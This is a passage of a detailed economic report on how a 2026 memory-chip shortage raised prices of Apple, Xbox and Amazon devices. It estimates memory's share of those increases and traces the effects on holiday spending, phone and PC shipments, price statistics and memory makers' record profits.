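| MacBook Air, 512 GB | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% | 25 June | Memory and storage |
| MacBook Pro, 1 TB | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18% | 25 June | Memory and storage |
| Mac mini, M4 Pro | $1,399 | $1,599 | 14% | 25 June | Memory and storage |
| iPad, entry level | $349 | $449 | 29% | 25 June | Memory and storage |
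| iPad Air, 128 GB | $599 | $749 | 25% | 25 June | Memory and storage |
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $400 | $500 | 25% | 1 August | Memory and storage |
| Xbox Series S, 1 TB | $450 | $600 | 33% | 1 August | Memory and storage |
| Xbox Series X, 1 TB | $650 | $800 | 23% | 1 August | Memory and storage |
| Echo Dot | $50 | $80 | 60% | 21 August | Memory and storage |
| Echo Show 11 | $220 | $250 | 14% | 21 August | Memory and storage |
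| Kindle, 16 GB | $110 | $150 | 36% | 21 August | Memory and storage |
| Kindle Paperwhite, 16 GB | $160 | $200 | 25% | 21 August | Memory and storage |
| Fire TV Stick HD | $35 | $40 | 14% | 21 August | Memory and storage |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | $60 | $85 | 42% | 21 August | Memory and storage |
| Eero 7 router set | $350 | $400 | 14% | 21 August | Memory and storage |
| Eero Pro 7 router set | $700 | $800 | 14% | 21 August | Memory and storage |
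| iPhone 18 Pro | $1,099 | $1,199 | 9% | 9 September | — |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max | $1,199 | $1,299 | 8% | 9 September | — |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | $450 | $500 | 11% | September | — |

Apple also raised the prices of its HomePod speakers and Apple TV boxes in June. It did not raise iPhone prices until September, when the existing iPhone 17 and iPhone Air went up, according to TechRadar's *I'm amazed how well the AirPods 5, iPhone 18 Pro*. The Daily Upside's *From iPads to XBoxes, Device Prices Soar as AI Hoards Memory Chips* puts Apple's June increases on laptops and tablets at 15 to 25 percent, although the cheapest iPad rose by 29 percent.

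Nintendo announced its price change in May, according to Modern Retail's *Electronics prices are starting to soar* (2026), and Full Cleared gives the new price. Samsung charged $100 more for its Galaxy S26 and S26+ phones than for the previous year's models. The research firm Gartner expected average 2026 prices to rise 17 percent for computers and 13 percent for smartphones, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *How AI's Big Appetite for Chips Hits Consumer Wallets*.

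### What memory did to the cost of a MacBook Air

Apple does not publish what its devices' parts cost, but its profit margin and the market price of memory allow a rough estimate for the MacBook Air. The blogger Nick Heer, whom Tsai quotes, puts Apple's hardware margin at 40.7 percent for the 2025 holiday quarter. If the $1,099 Air earned that average margin, it cost Apple about $652 to make and deliver.

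The Air has 16 gigabytes of DRAM, worth $384 at Team Group's September 2026 price. Average contract prices had risen about 4.9-fold in a year, so the same DRAM would have cost about $78 in the third quarter of 2025. If the 512 gigabytes of flash cost another $40 at that time, the two kinds of memory came to $118, or 18 percent of the cost of the laptop.

The rise in Apple's memory costs is not public, but Microsoft has said that by June, Xbox was paying more than 2.5 times as much for console memory and storage. The table applies that increase to the MacBook Air and keeps all other costs the same.

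| MacBook Air, estimated | Autumn 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM and flash | $118 | $295 |
| All other costs | $534 | $534 |
| Total cost | $652 | $829 |
| Memory's share of the cost | 18% | 36% |
| Price that keeps profit at $447 | $1,099 | $1,276 |
| Price that keeps the margin at 40.7% | $1,099 | $1,398 |

The last two prices differ by $122 because a company that keeps its percentage margin constant also earns a profit on the extra memory cost. At a margin of 40.7 percent, each extra dollar of cost adds $1.69 to the price.

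Apple's actual price of $1,299 is much closer to the lower figure. On these estimates, Apple would earn $470 on each Air, slightly more than before, but its margin would fall to about 36 percent. Memory would account for $177 of the $200 price rise. If 16 gigabytes of DRAM had cost only $54 in 2025, as the earlier estimate from HBM prices suggests, memory would account for $141.

Apple may have paid more or less than Microsoft for its memory. A 2.7-fold rise in Apple's memory costs would account for the whole $200 increase, and average contract prices for conventional DRAM had risen about 4.3-fold by then. Memory alone could therefore explain the increase, though this does not prove that Apple passed on only its added costs.

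Apple also raised prices more on laptops with more memory or storage. The MacBook Neo has half the DRAM and storage of the Air, and its price rose half as much. The MacBook Pro has twice the storage of the Air, and its price rose $100 more.

### Why Apple held out until June

Apple had a stock of cheaper parts, which it said in April had helped keep its gross margins above Wall Street's expectations, according to BNN Bloomberg. Its hardware margin fell only from 40.7 percent in the holiday quarter to 38.7 percent in the next one. Memory may not account for all of that fall, because the two quarters had different mixes of products. On a $1,099 laptop, two percentage points are worth $22, far less than the $200 that Apple later added to the price. Most of that increase probably covered memory that Apple had yet to use.

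Apple had also made large profits on extra memory. Before the shortage, it charged $200 to add 8 gigabytes to a MacBook Air. On the estimate above, the additional DRAM would have cost about $39 in the third quarter of 2025. At Team Group's September 2026 price, it would have cost $192, leaving almost no profit from the upgrade to offset the higher cost of memory in the basic models.

Apple could also draw on profit from services such as app sales and subscriptions, which had a margin of 76.7 percent. Some analysts, including Ming-Chi Kuo, expected it to use that profit to keep hardware prices roughly stable, which was reasonable because Apple earns money from its customers for years. But a buyer who pays $200 less for a MacBook does not necessarily spend more on apps, so the services business gives Apple only a limited reason to subsidise the laptop.

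Apple seldom changes a price between one model and the next. The blogger John Gruber, also in Tsai's collection, argues that Apple treats prices as part of a product's brand rather than letting them follow component costs. A company that prices this way will tend to wait and then make one large change instead of the several small ones a PC maker might make.

Some DRAM contract prices rose by as much as 89 percent in the second quarter, according to The Daily Upside. Apple raised its own prices on 25 June, eight days after chief executive Tim Cook warned that increases were unavoidable. The company said it had never seen the price of a component rise so far or so fast, according to CBS News' *Apple and Microsoft announce price hikes amid soaring chip costs* (2026).

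The date also fell just before a new quarter, when many contract prices change. The terms of Apple's memory contracts are secret, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Apple had more reason to be careful with the iPhone, its largest source of income. Nabila Popal of the research firm IDC suggested that Apple might have raised Mac prices first to prepare customers for more expensive phones. She expected that after a $300 rise on some Macs, a rise of $100 or $200 on an iPhone would seem small. Apple added $100 to the iPhone 18 Pro in September, less than many analysts had predicted over the summer, as Charlton points out. A simpler explanation for why Mac prices rose first is that Apple normally sets new iPhone prices in September.

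Investors expected Apple's competitors to suffer at least as much. Apple's shares fell 6 percent on the day it raised prices, and Dell's were down more than 8 percent during trading. Several analysts told Reuters that other device makers might have to raise prices more sharply, because Apple's close ties with suppliers had protected it from part of the rise in memory costs.

### Xbox consoles sold below cost

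Xbox explained that companies typically sell consoles, unlike phones, computers and speakers, for less than they cost to make. Console makers hope to recover the loss from games and subscriptions. When memory becomes more expensive, Microsoft loses more on every console unless it raises the price.

The increase may not have covered all of the added memory cost. The Series X has 16 gigabytes of DRAM and 1 terabyte of flash, which would have cost $158 at the 2025 prices assumed for the MacBook Air. A 2.5-fold rise would add $237, and Microsoft's $150 price increase would cover about 63 percent of that. For the 512-gigabyte Series S, which has 10 gigabytes of DRAM, the same calculation gives an added cost of about $133. Its $100 price increase would cover 75 percent.

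These figures are rough because consoles use graphics memory, which has its own price. Microsoft's descriptions of its costs also differ. Asha Sharma, who runs Xbox, wrote that storage components cost more than twice as much in February as the previous autumn and had since doubled again, according to The Shortcut's *Xbox Series X25 Limited Edition price could be higher than expected*. Sharma added that memory costs had risen in a broadly similar way. That implies a fourfold rise in memory costs, well above the 2.5-fold rise in Microsoft's June announcement. If memory did cost four times as much as before, the pass-through on the Series X would be only about 32 percent.

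Microsoft expected the 2.5-fold increase to double again by the autumn of 2027, which roughly matches Sharma's forecast that storage would cost over five times as much by that year's holidays as two years earlier. Microsoft therefore had a reason to set the August price with future purchases in mind.

Microsoft also had a reason not to pass on the full increase in memory costs. Losing a console sale meant losing game sales too, and the company was counting on a strong list of releases, including Grand Theft Auto VI. The new $500 price of the smaller Series S matches Nintendo's September price for the Switch 2, so a larger increase would have made the cheapest Xbox more expensive than the Switch 2.

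Microsoft tried to make the higher prices easier to pay. It expanded instalment plans, offered interest-free financing for up to 12 months and worked with shops to resell used consoles. It also sold refurbished consoles for up to $100 less than new ones. Selling used and refurbished consoles can supply more customers without using new memory chips.

### Why the Echo Dot rose by 60 percent

Amazon added $30 to the prices of both the Echo Dot and the Echo Show 11, a speaker with a screen. That raised the Dot's price by 60 percent and the Show's by 14 percent. A cheap device may need less memory than an expensive one, but it still needs some, and its other parts cost so little that memory soon becomes the largest part of the total cost.

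An 8-gigabit (1-gigabyte) DDR4 chip cost $26 in September 2026, more than half the old shop price of an Echo Dot. Amazon does not say what it pays for memory, and it may well pay less. If the Dot contains one such chip and the chip's price slightly more than doubled in a year, memory added about $14 to the device's cost, or about $7 if it has half a gigabyte. Higher flash prices would add to that.

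On this estimate, the increase in DRAM costs accounts for between a quarter and a half of the Dot's price rise. The share could be higher because the chip's price had more than doubled. Amazon may also have taken the opportunity to improve a weak margin, since it had long sold its speakers cheaply in the hope that people would use them to shop and subscribe.

Amazon's other price increases do not follow memory costs closely either. The Fire TV Stick HD also needs DRAM and flash, yet its price rose by only $5. Amazon may have kept the increase small because a cheap streaming stick brings viewers to its films and advertising. The prices of both sets of eero routers rose by 14 percent, or $50 for one and $100 for the other. The equal percentages suggest that Amazon applied a common markup across the range rather than pricing each product by its chips.

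Amazon left the prices of its Ring doorbells and cameras unchanged. Many Ring owners pay a monthly fee to store video, so Amazon can earn back a higher hardware cost over several years. It has not said whether this is why it did not raise the prices.

A spokeswoman told Herrera that Amazon had raised its prices "after absorbing these increases for as long as we could". Amazon's cloud business also buys memory, so it competes with the company's speaker business for supply. In July, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion and attributed the increase to higher memory costs.

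Cheap laptops have the same problem as the Echo Dot. Suppose a $450 laptop has half the memory of a MacBook Air and earns its maker a $25 profit. On the earlier estimate, the memory would cost about $88 more, so the maker would lose $63 on each laptop at the old price. To earn $25 again, it would have to charge $538, or 20 percent more. The same $88 would add only 5 percent to the price of an $1,800 laptop. For this reason, Gartner predicted that PCs under $500 would disappear.

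The MacBook Neo, Apple's cheapest laptop, is a partial exception to the pattern. Its price rose by 17 percent, about the same as the more expensive models, because it contains less memory. The price of a cheap device rises by a larger percentage when the device's memory is not reduced in proportion to its price. Apple also saved money on the processor by using an older iPhone chip.

### Tariffs, exchange rates and new features

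The MacBook Pro gives the clearest evidence that memory raised prices. Oreskovic reports that the laptop cost $1,699 on Monday and $1,999 on Thursday, with no change to the machine. No other cost is likely to have risen by $300 in three days. Apple had been holding the price down, so the timing of the increase does not show when its costs rose.

It is harder to tell how much memory costs raised the prices of new models, because the products changed too. The iPhone 18 Pro costs $100 more than the 17 Pro. The MacBook Pro models released earlier in 2026 cost $100 to $400 more than the 2024 versions and had new processors. Samsung doubled the base storage of the Galaxy S26 to 256 gigabytes when it raised the price by $100, so customers were paying for extra memory as well as higher memory prices. The September increases on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air are better evidence of higher costs, because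 Apple was already selling those phones.

Tariffs explain part of the longer rise in Xbox prices. Microsoft had already raised them in May and October 2025, according to Game Informer's *Xbox consoles are getting another price increase in August* (2026). The October increase of $20 to $70 applied only in the United States, and DLCompare's *Microsoft hikes US Xbox prices across all models due to tariffs* attributes it to import duties. DLCompare, a price comparison site, gives little support for that explanation, but US tariffs would fit an increase limited to the United States.

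An Xbox Series X sold for $500 in the United States before May 2025. The price rose to $600 that month, to $650 in October and to $800 in August 2026. Microsoft blamed memory for the August increase of $150, which is half of the total rise. Attributing the full $300 to AI data centres would double the amount that Microsoft blamed on memory.

The August 2026 increase applied worldwide, so American tariffs are unlikely to be its main cause. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon did not blame tariffs in the statements that accompanied their 2026 increases. Tariffs can still add to the effect of memory costs, because a duty set as a percentage of an imported product's value rises when its chips become more expensive. A hypothetical 10 percent tariff, for example, would add almost $18 in duty to the $177 of extra memory cost in the MacBook Air.

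European Xbox prices rose by up to 50 percent, much more than American ones, according to Lilly's *Microsoft Rolls Out Steep Xbox Console Price Hikes Across Europe* (2026). Memory alone cannot explain the gap, because the chips in a console cost about the same wherever Microsoft sells it. The October 2025 increase did not apply in Europe, so Microsoft may have been catching up. European shelf prices also include value-added tax, which at a rate of 20 percent turns a $150 pre-tax increase into $180. Exchange rates can widen or narrow the gap, since makers usually buy memory in dollars and European customers pay in euros or pounds.

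Memory can explain a much larger share of the 2026 price rise for some devices in this comparison than for others. These figures use the estimates above and exclude any extra profit margin on the more expensive memory.

| Device | Price rise in 2026 | Estimated extra memory cost | How much memory can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, 512 GB | $200 | $141–177 | About 70–90% |
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $100 | About $133 | All of it |
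| Xbox Series X, 1 TB | $150 | About $237 | All of it |
| Echo Dot | $30 | $7–14, plus flash | A quarter to a half, or more |

The Echo Dot estimate is the weakest because both the amount of memory in the device and the price Amazon pays for it are uncertain. The Xbox result is firmer. Even if Microsoft's extra memory cost were a third lower than estimated, it would still exceed or roughly match the Series X price increase and equal nearly 90 percent of the Series S increase.

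### Holiday prices set in summer

Apple set its laptop prices five months before Thanksgiving. Microsoft announced its increases on the same day but gave customers until 1 August to buy at the old prices. Advance notice can prompt people to buy sooner, as Heer observed after Cook's warning. Amazon changed its prices overnight, three months before the holiday. Apple's new iPhone prices and Nintendo's increase followed in September.

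The memory inside these devices was often older still. A console on a shop shelf in November might have left the factory in September with chips that Microsoft bought in July. November's contract price therefore had little effect on what that console cost to make. If memory had become cheaper that month, Microsoft would still have had to sell the consoles it had already built with expensive chips.

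Because of the same delay, the contract price increases of late 2026 will mostly affect devices sold in 2027. A company that expects higher memory prices can raise its own price early, as Microsoft may have done, or accept a lower profit until its next model. It can also keep the new list price and offer temporary discounts. Amazon told Herrera in August that it would run promotions throughout the year, so a holiday shopper might pay less than the Echo Dot's $80 list price.

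## What shoppers bought and paid in the 2026 holiday season

Americans spent more on electronics over Thanksgiving weekend in 2026 than a year earlier, despite higher list prices. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which tracks purchases on US shopping sites, puts online spending from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday at $48.6 billion, up 9.9 percent. On Cyber Monday, shoppers spent $4.2 billion on electronics, up 13.5 percent, the fastest growth of any category Adobe lists.

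Growth was slower when physical stores were included. Mastercard, which estimates spending across all forms of payment, found that sales of electronics and software rose nearly 8 percent on Black Friday, according to AP's *US shoppers spent billions on Black Friday while seeking wide-ranging deals* (2026). Total retail sales, excluding cars and petrol, rose 5.8 percent. Part of the larger increase Adobe reported probably came from people who used to buy in stores, since two firms that count store visitors found 3 to 4 percent fewer than on the previous Black Friday.

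Mastercard's category also includes video games, and Grand Theft Auto VI came out the week before Thanksgiving. Sales of electronics and software were 37.9 percent higher than a year earlier on 18 November and 43.5 percent higher on 19 November, according to Yicai's *美国人“黑五”爆买AI与科技产品* (2026), a Chinese business report. Some of the game's buyers also bought a console, and PlayStation 5s sold out at some Best Buy stores on Black Friday. But downloading the game requires no new memory chips, so these figures overstate demand for devices.

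The National Retail Federation (NRF), the largest US retail trade group, counted a record 219.7 million shoppers over the five-day Thanksgiving weekend (*Record 219.7 Million Consumers Shop Over Thanksgiving Holiday Weekend*, 2026). It still kept its forecast for the whole season unchanged (Howland, *NRF sticks to holiday forecast even after record Black Friday*, 2026). A strong weekend may only bring December purchases forward. In a Circana survey, 43 percent of consumers planned to do the largest part of their holiday shopping that weekend (*Consumers Are Extending the Season, Not Replacing Black Friday*, 2026).

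### Discounts on higher list prices

Shops offered large holiday discounts on technology, although an executive at the memory distributor Neumonda had warned in September that Christmas would not be the time for bargains (Evertiq, *Will there be no tech under the Christmas tree this year?*, 2026). Adobe found that discounts peaked on Cyber Monday at 32 percent off list price for electronics, 24 percent for computers and 23 percent for televisions. It also found that deals across all categories were slightly better than in 2025.

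If a device's list price has gone up, a shopper may pay more than the old list price even with a discount. For each device, the table shows list prices before and after the 2026 increases and the discount that would bring the new price back to the old one.

| Device | Old list price | New list price | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | $50 | $80 | 38% |
| Kindle, 16 GB | $110 | $150 | 27% |
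| iPad, entry level | $349 | $449 | 22% |
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $400 | $500 | 20% |
| Xbox Series X, 1 TB | $650 | $800 | 19% |
| MacBook Air, 512 GB | $1,099 | $1,299 | 15% |

At 32 percent off, an Echo Dot would cost $54, more than its full price in July. A MacBook Air at 24 percent off would cost $987, below its old list price of $1,099. But shops discount laptops every November, so comparing a sale price with the old list price overstates the savings. If a shop once sold the Air for 23 percent off the old list price, or $846, it would have to take 35 percent off the new one to match it.

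Some large discounts were on devices that contain very little memory. Yicai reports, for example, that Walmart cut Apple's AirPods Pro 3 earphones from $249 to $149. A shop can discount such devices heavily without worrying about what the next shipment will cost. That may be one reason why Adobe's figure for the peak discount was eight percentage points lower for computers than for electronics.

Adobe expected the discounts to shrink after Cyber Monday. *Cyber Monday on track to set online spending record* (D'Innocenzio and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Vivek Pandya, Adobe's director of digital insights, predicted that electronics discounts would average about 9 percent in the ten days before Christmas. At 9 percent off, every device in the table would cost more than its old list price.

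### How spending can rise while unit sales fall

Suppose a shop sold 100 laptops at $800 each last November and 90 at $1,000 this November. Its revenue rose from $80,000 to $90,000, or 12.5 percent, although it sold 10 percent fewer laptops. The change in units equals the change in revenue divided by the change in average price: 1.125 ÷ 1.25 = 0.9.

The table applies this to the two estimates of electronics spending. The last row uses Gartner's forecast that average computer prices would rise 17 percent in 2026.

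| If the average price rose by | Units, if spending rose 7.9% (Mastercard, Black Friday) | Units, if spending rose 13.5% (Adobe, Cyber Monday) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +8% | +14% |
| 5% | +3% | +8% |
| 10% | −2% | +3% |
| 17% | −8% | −3% |

Some evidence suggests that Americans bought more goods overall. The software company Salesforce, which tracks online sales at many retailers, found that orders placed from the Tuesday before Thanksgiving through the Sunday after it rose 5 percent, while spending rose 3.7 percent. The average order was therefore worth about 1 percent less. Salesforce also found that average selling prices were level with the previous year or down by a percentage point or two. Analysts at Salesforce and Adobe concluded that people were buying more, rather than just paying more.

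That conclusion covers all kinds of goods, from shampoo to Lego, and electronics could easily be an exception. Electronics made up 27 percent of online spending on Cyber Monday. If their prices rose 8 percent and all other prices fell 3 percent, the overall average would hardly change. Mastercard's economists did list competition for memory chips among the causes of higher consumer prices, along with transport costs caused by the war with Iran.

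The NRF expected higher prices to account for about half of the season's 4.1 percent sales growth, according to ABC News' *Necessities join gifts in Black Friday shopping carts* (2026). Salesforce's finding of flat prices does not directly contradict this, because the NRF's forecast covers two months and includes physical stores.

The most expensive electronics also made up a larger share of units sold on Cyber Monday. Adobe reports that this share rose by 67 percent but does not give the starting share or the period of comparison. A rise from 10 percent to about 17 percent, for example, would fit that figure. Yicai reported that 69 percent of units sold were in the highest price range, probably mistaking a rise in the share for the share itself.

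The 67 percent figure may be relative to an ordinary day rather than the previous Cyber Monday, just as Adobe compares sales of household essentials with October. If so, it shows that shoppers wait for a sale to buy an expensive device, which they would do with or without a memory shortage.

Shoppers do not seem to have relied more on instalment plans. Spending through "buy now, pay later" services rose 6 percent on Cyber Monday, more slowly than total online spending, so its share of online spending slipped from about 7.3 to 7.1 percent. In Adobe's survey, electronics were among the purchases people were most likely to make with these services. The spending figures exclude store financing and credit cards, so people may still have borrowed more in other ways.

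### How price statistics treat a laptop with less memory

An average selling price rises when people switch to more expensive models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the US consumer price index, tries to exclude that effect by tracking the price of the same product from month to month, including any sale price. When a shop stops selling a product, the Bureau chooses a replacement and estimates how much of the price difference is due to quality.

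The Bureau can estimate the value of a feature with a hedonic regression, a statistical model fitted to the prices and features of many products. The model estimates how much shoppers pay for each feature, such as another 8 gigabytes of memory. The Bureau can also use the price of the feature itself. In both cases, it removes the feature's value from the comparison, so a laptop that loses memory and keeps its price counts as more expensive.

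The size of the adjustment depends on which date's memory price the statistician uses. A maker might replace a $1,000 laptop with one that has 8 gigabytes less DRAM at the same price. By this report's earlier estimates, those 8 gigabytes cost about $39 in the third quarter of 2025 and $192 in September 2026.

| Method | Calculation | Price increase |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $1,000 ÷ $1,000 | 0% |
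| Take the old value of the memory off the old price | $1,000 ÷ $961 | 4% |
| Add the new value of the memory to the new price | $1,192 ÷ $1,000 | 19% |

Both adjustments are defensible. The first compares two laptops with less memory, and the second compares two with more. They usually give similar results because the price of a feature seldom changes fivefold in a year. During a shortage like this one, an index that relies on old values for features can miss much of what shoppers lose when makers cut memory.

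The same adjustment reduces the measured price increase when a product improves. Samsung charged $100 more for the Galaxy S26 but doubled its base storage. If a statistician values the extra storage at $60, only $40 counts as a price rise, even though a shopper who did not want more storage still pays the full $100.

### Phone and PC shipments before the holidays

Worldwide shipments before the holidays were much weaker than American spending. Makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent fewer than a year earlier and the largest fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). PC shipments fell 20.1 percent, according to the IDC figure cited by Hetzscholdt. Hale (2026) reports the same fall, rounded, in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*.

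IDC changed its forecast for 2026 phone shipments four times in about a year. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, by IDC analysts Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), gives the May and August figures. Hetzscholdt's AI-written report is the only source for the November and February figures and for the August forecast of 2027 shipments. The December figures come from Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

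| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | — |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | — |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | — |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | −2.9% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% |

IDC's December forecast looks better than its August forecast for 2026 but is worse over 2026 and 2027 combined. The August figures implied that 2027 shipments would be 19 percent below those of 2025, and the December figures implied a drop of 25 percent.

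Stockpiling may explain why 2026 improved. IDC noted in October that some phone makers had raised production plans, despite weak sales, because they expected parts to be harder to get in 2027. A phone counts as shipped when it leaves the maker for a shop or distributor, even if nobody has bought it. If shops still have those phones in January, they will order fewer in 2027.

Sales to customers also fell in China. IDC's comparison shows phone sales down 22 percent during the Double 11 promotions, China's nearest equivalent to Black Friday, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Because this figure counts sales to customers, stockpiling by shops cannot hide a fall in it.

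IDC expects PC shipments to fall too, by 13.9 percent in 2026 and another 11.2 percent in 2027, to 227 million, according to InternetUA's *Смартфони можуть стати розкішшю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. That would be the lowest level since 2005, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

IDC expects the average phone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026. Even with 14 percent fewer phones, the industry's revenue would still grow by about 11 percent (0.86 × 1.287 = 1.107).

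### Buyers of cheap phones lose the most

Phones priced below $200 account for all of the market's expected decline between 2025 and 2027. Makers shipped 533 million of them in 2025, and IDC now expects about 180 million in 2027, 快科技 reports. That is a drop of about 353 million, while the whole market is expected to shrink by about 314 million. Shipments of phones above $200 would therefore grow by nearly 40 million, or 5 percent.

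Some of those 353 million phones will still be sold, but at a higher price. A phone that goes from $180 to $220, for example, no longer counts as cheap. Its buyer pays $40 more, while someone who cannot afford $220 goes without a new phone.

GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the loss of cheap models also raises the average price, even if no individual phone becomes more expensive. IDC forecasts that the average price will rise from about $455 in 2025 to $682 in 2027. If phones below $200 sell for $130 on average (an assumption), and average prices above and below $200 stay at their 2025 levels, the shift away from cheap phones alone would raise the overall average to about $585, which accounts for a little over half of the increase. The true share is probably smaller, because this calculation counts a phone repriced from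 $180 to $220 as a shift away from cheap phones rather than a price increase.

Phones under $100 are in the most trouble. Makers shipped 173 million of them in 2025, but shipments fell by almost 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026. IDC's Nabila Popal and colleagues write that this part of the market faces an "existential crisis". In February, Popal reportedly said such phones would be "permanently uneconomical", even after memory prices stabilise.

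The cost of memory makes the warning believable. At Team Group's September price of $3 per gigabit, 3 gigabytes of DRAM cost $72. Phones use low-power DRAM, often of an older type, and large makers may pay less. Even at half that price, DRAM would take up more than a third of a $99 phone's retail price, before the maker paid for the screen, battery, processor or flash. The word "permanently" is harder to defend, because memory has become cheaper after every earlier boom, and a maker could return to the $99 phone if that happened again.

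Poorer countries depend most on these phones. IDC expected shipments in emerging markets to fall by more than 20 percent in 2026. Hetzscholdt cites a Counterpoint estimate that retail phone prices rose 21 percent in India during 2026, compared with 15 percent worldwide.

Buyers of expensive phones can spread a price increase over time. A $100 increase in the price of an iPhone adds $2.78 a month to an interest-free 36-month plan, and Popal and colleagues note that such plans are more common in countries like the United States and Britain. In August, they expected iPhone shipments to fall 1.3 percent in 2026 and shipments of Android phones, which include nearly all the cheapest models, to fall 24.3 percent. This difference helps explain how a record phone slump and a record Thanksgiving weekend could happen in the same season.

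The benefits of a strong weekend were also uneven within the United States. Yicai cites an estimate from the insurer Allianz Trade that the richest 30 percent of households account for 51 percent of consumer spending. Those households can keep total sales growing while others buy less. But Allianz Trade found that electronics were the only category in which Americans at every income level planned to buy more.

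Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that memory costs are also pushing affordable computers out of the market. In *U.S PC shipments drop 7%*, Martindale (2026) found in July that the shortage was squeezing the budget end of the American market most.

Schools and small firms often buy such machines from a fixed budget. By the earlier estimate, a maker that wants to keep its profit unchanged would raise the price of a $450 laptop to $538. At that price, a school with $100,000 can buy 185 laptops instead of 222, so 37 pupils would have to share a computer or keep an old one. A large company facing the same increase can more easily move money from elsewhere, or order early and store the machines.

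### How buyers adapted

Many people are keeping their devices longer, according to IDC, and its shipment figures suggest roughly how much longer. If the number of phone users stays the same and each replaced a phone every 36 months in 2025, a 14 percent fall in sales means they now wait about 42 months. IDC's forecast for 2027 would raise that to 48 months. Some of the fall comes from people who switched to used phones, so the average wait may be shorter.

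People who keep their phones longer eventually stop receiving security updates. But longer use also helps end the shortage, because a phone kept for another year needs no new chips.

IDC's Kiranjeet Kaur advised people who could not put off a phone purchase to look for holiday offers rather than wait for prices to ease. Gangwar reports that IDC expects makers to raise phone prices by 10 to 30 percent in 2027. Brecher writes in *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops* that shoppers should not expect this year's deals to return next Christmas.

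Online spending was up 9.1 percent in the first three weeks of November, according to ABC News. That figure covers all goods, and discounts also started early, so fear of higher electronics prices may have had little to do with the increase. If many people did buy laptops in November 2026 that they would otherwise have bought in 2027, sales will be weaker next year.

In Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei market, a merchant told The Korea Daily that customers who only needed to edit documents should buy a laptop without a separate graphics processor. Such a laptop avoids the cost of dedicated graphics memory. Stalls gave their best display space to smart glasses for 69 yuan (about $10) and smart rings for 100 yuan ($14), which need little memory and rely on the owner's phone for most of their computing.

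Adobe's Cyber Monday bestsellers included the MacBook Neo, Apple's cheapest laptop, along with the more expensive MacBook Air and Apple's folding iPhone Duo. There was no clear sign that American shoppers were settling for cheaper devices.

Buying used is the most direct way to avoid the price of new memory, and Microsoft and its retail partners encouraged shoppers to buy used Xboxes. But used phones have become more valuable as a source of chips, and traders who strip them for memory leave fewer for people who might buy one because they can no longer find a new $99 phone.

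### Figures still due after early December

By 5 December, the published results for Thanksgiving weekend showed how much people spent on electronics but not how many devices they bought. Circana records both units and prices at American shops, but it had apparently not released either for the weekend. In October it had expected holiday spending to end up somewhere between a 1 percent fall and a 2.5 percent rise (Barrett, 2026, *Circana's 2026 Holiday Study Finds Consumers Spending Selectively, Not Stepping Away*). Unit figures for laptops, tablets and consoles would largely settle whether higher prices kept Americans from buying them.

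In early statements to D'Innocenzio and Grantham-Philips, Target, Walmart and Amazon named popular products, such as Lego sets, squishy toys and advent calendars, but gave no totals for electronics.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes November's consumer price index around mid-December. The index will cover the whole month, so a few days of deep discounts will have a limited effect on it. IDC and its competitors usually publish fourth-quarter shipments in January. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon report results a few weeks later, and Best Buy, whose financial year ends after the January sales, follows around the start of March. By then shops will also know how many gifts people have returned.

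## Record profits and the dispute over blame and remedies

Cloud companies, device makers and shoppers all paid more for memory in 2026, and most of the extra money went to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Together, the three companies made about $187 billion in operating profit in their latest quarters. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of production, research and running the business.

The SK hynix figures in the table come from the company's announcement (SK hynix, 2026) and Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). The Samsung figures come from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) and 凤凰网's *三星三季度净利增逾5倍，手机业务亏损4亿美元* (2026), and the Micron figures come from 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026). The Korean companies' quarter ended on 30 September and Micron's on 3 September.

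| | Revenue | Change on a year earlier | Operating profit | Change on a year earlier | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, whole company | 195.3 trillion won | +127% | 107.4 trillion won ($80 billion) | +783% | 55% |
| Samsung, chip division | 147.1 trillion won | +344% | 106.5 trillion won ($80 billion) | +1,421% | 72% |
| SK hynix | 104.6 trillion won | +328% | 83.3 trillion won ($63 billion) | +632% | 80% |
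| Micron | $54.2 billion | +379% | $43.8 billion | +1,097% | 81% |

Micron's adjusted gross margin, calculated before deducting research and overhead costs, was 87.0 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026). Every $100 of memory sold therefore cost about $13 to make, down from about $54 a year earlier.

Buyers of phone and PC memory paid at least as high a markup as cloud companies did. Micron's gross margin was 90 percent in its phone and PC business and 83 percent in its cloud memory business, according to 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Micron expects the gap between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow as HBM prices rise in 2027.

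### Samsung gained on chips and lost money on devices

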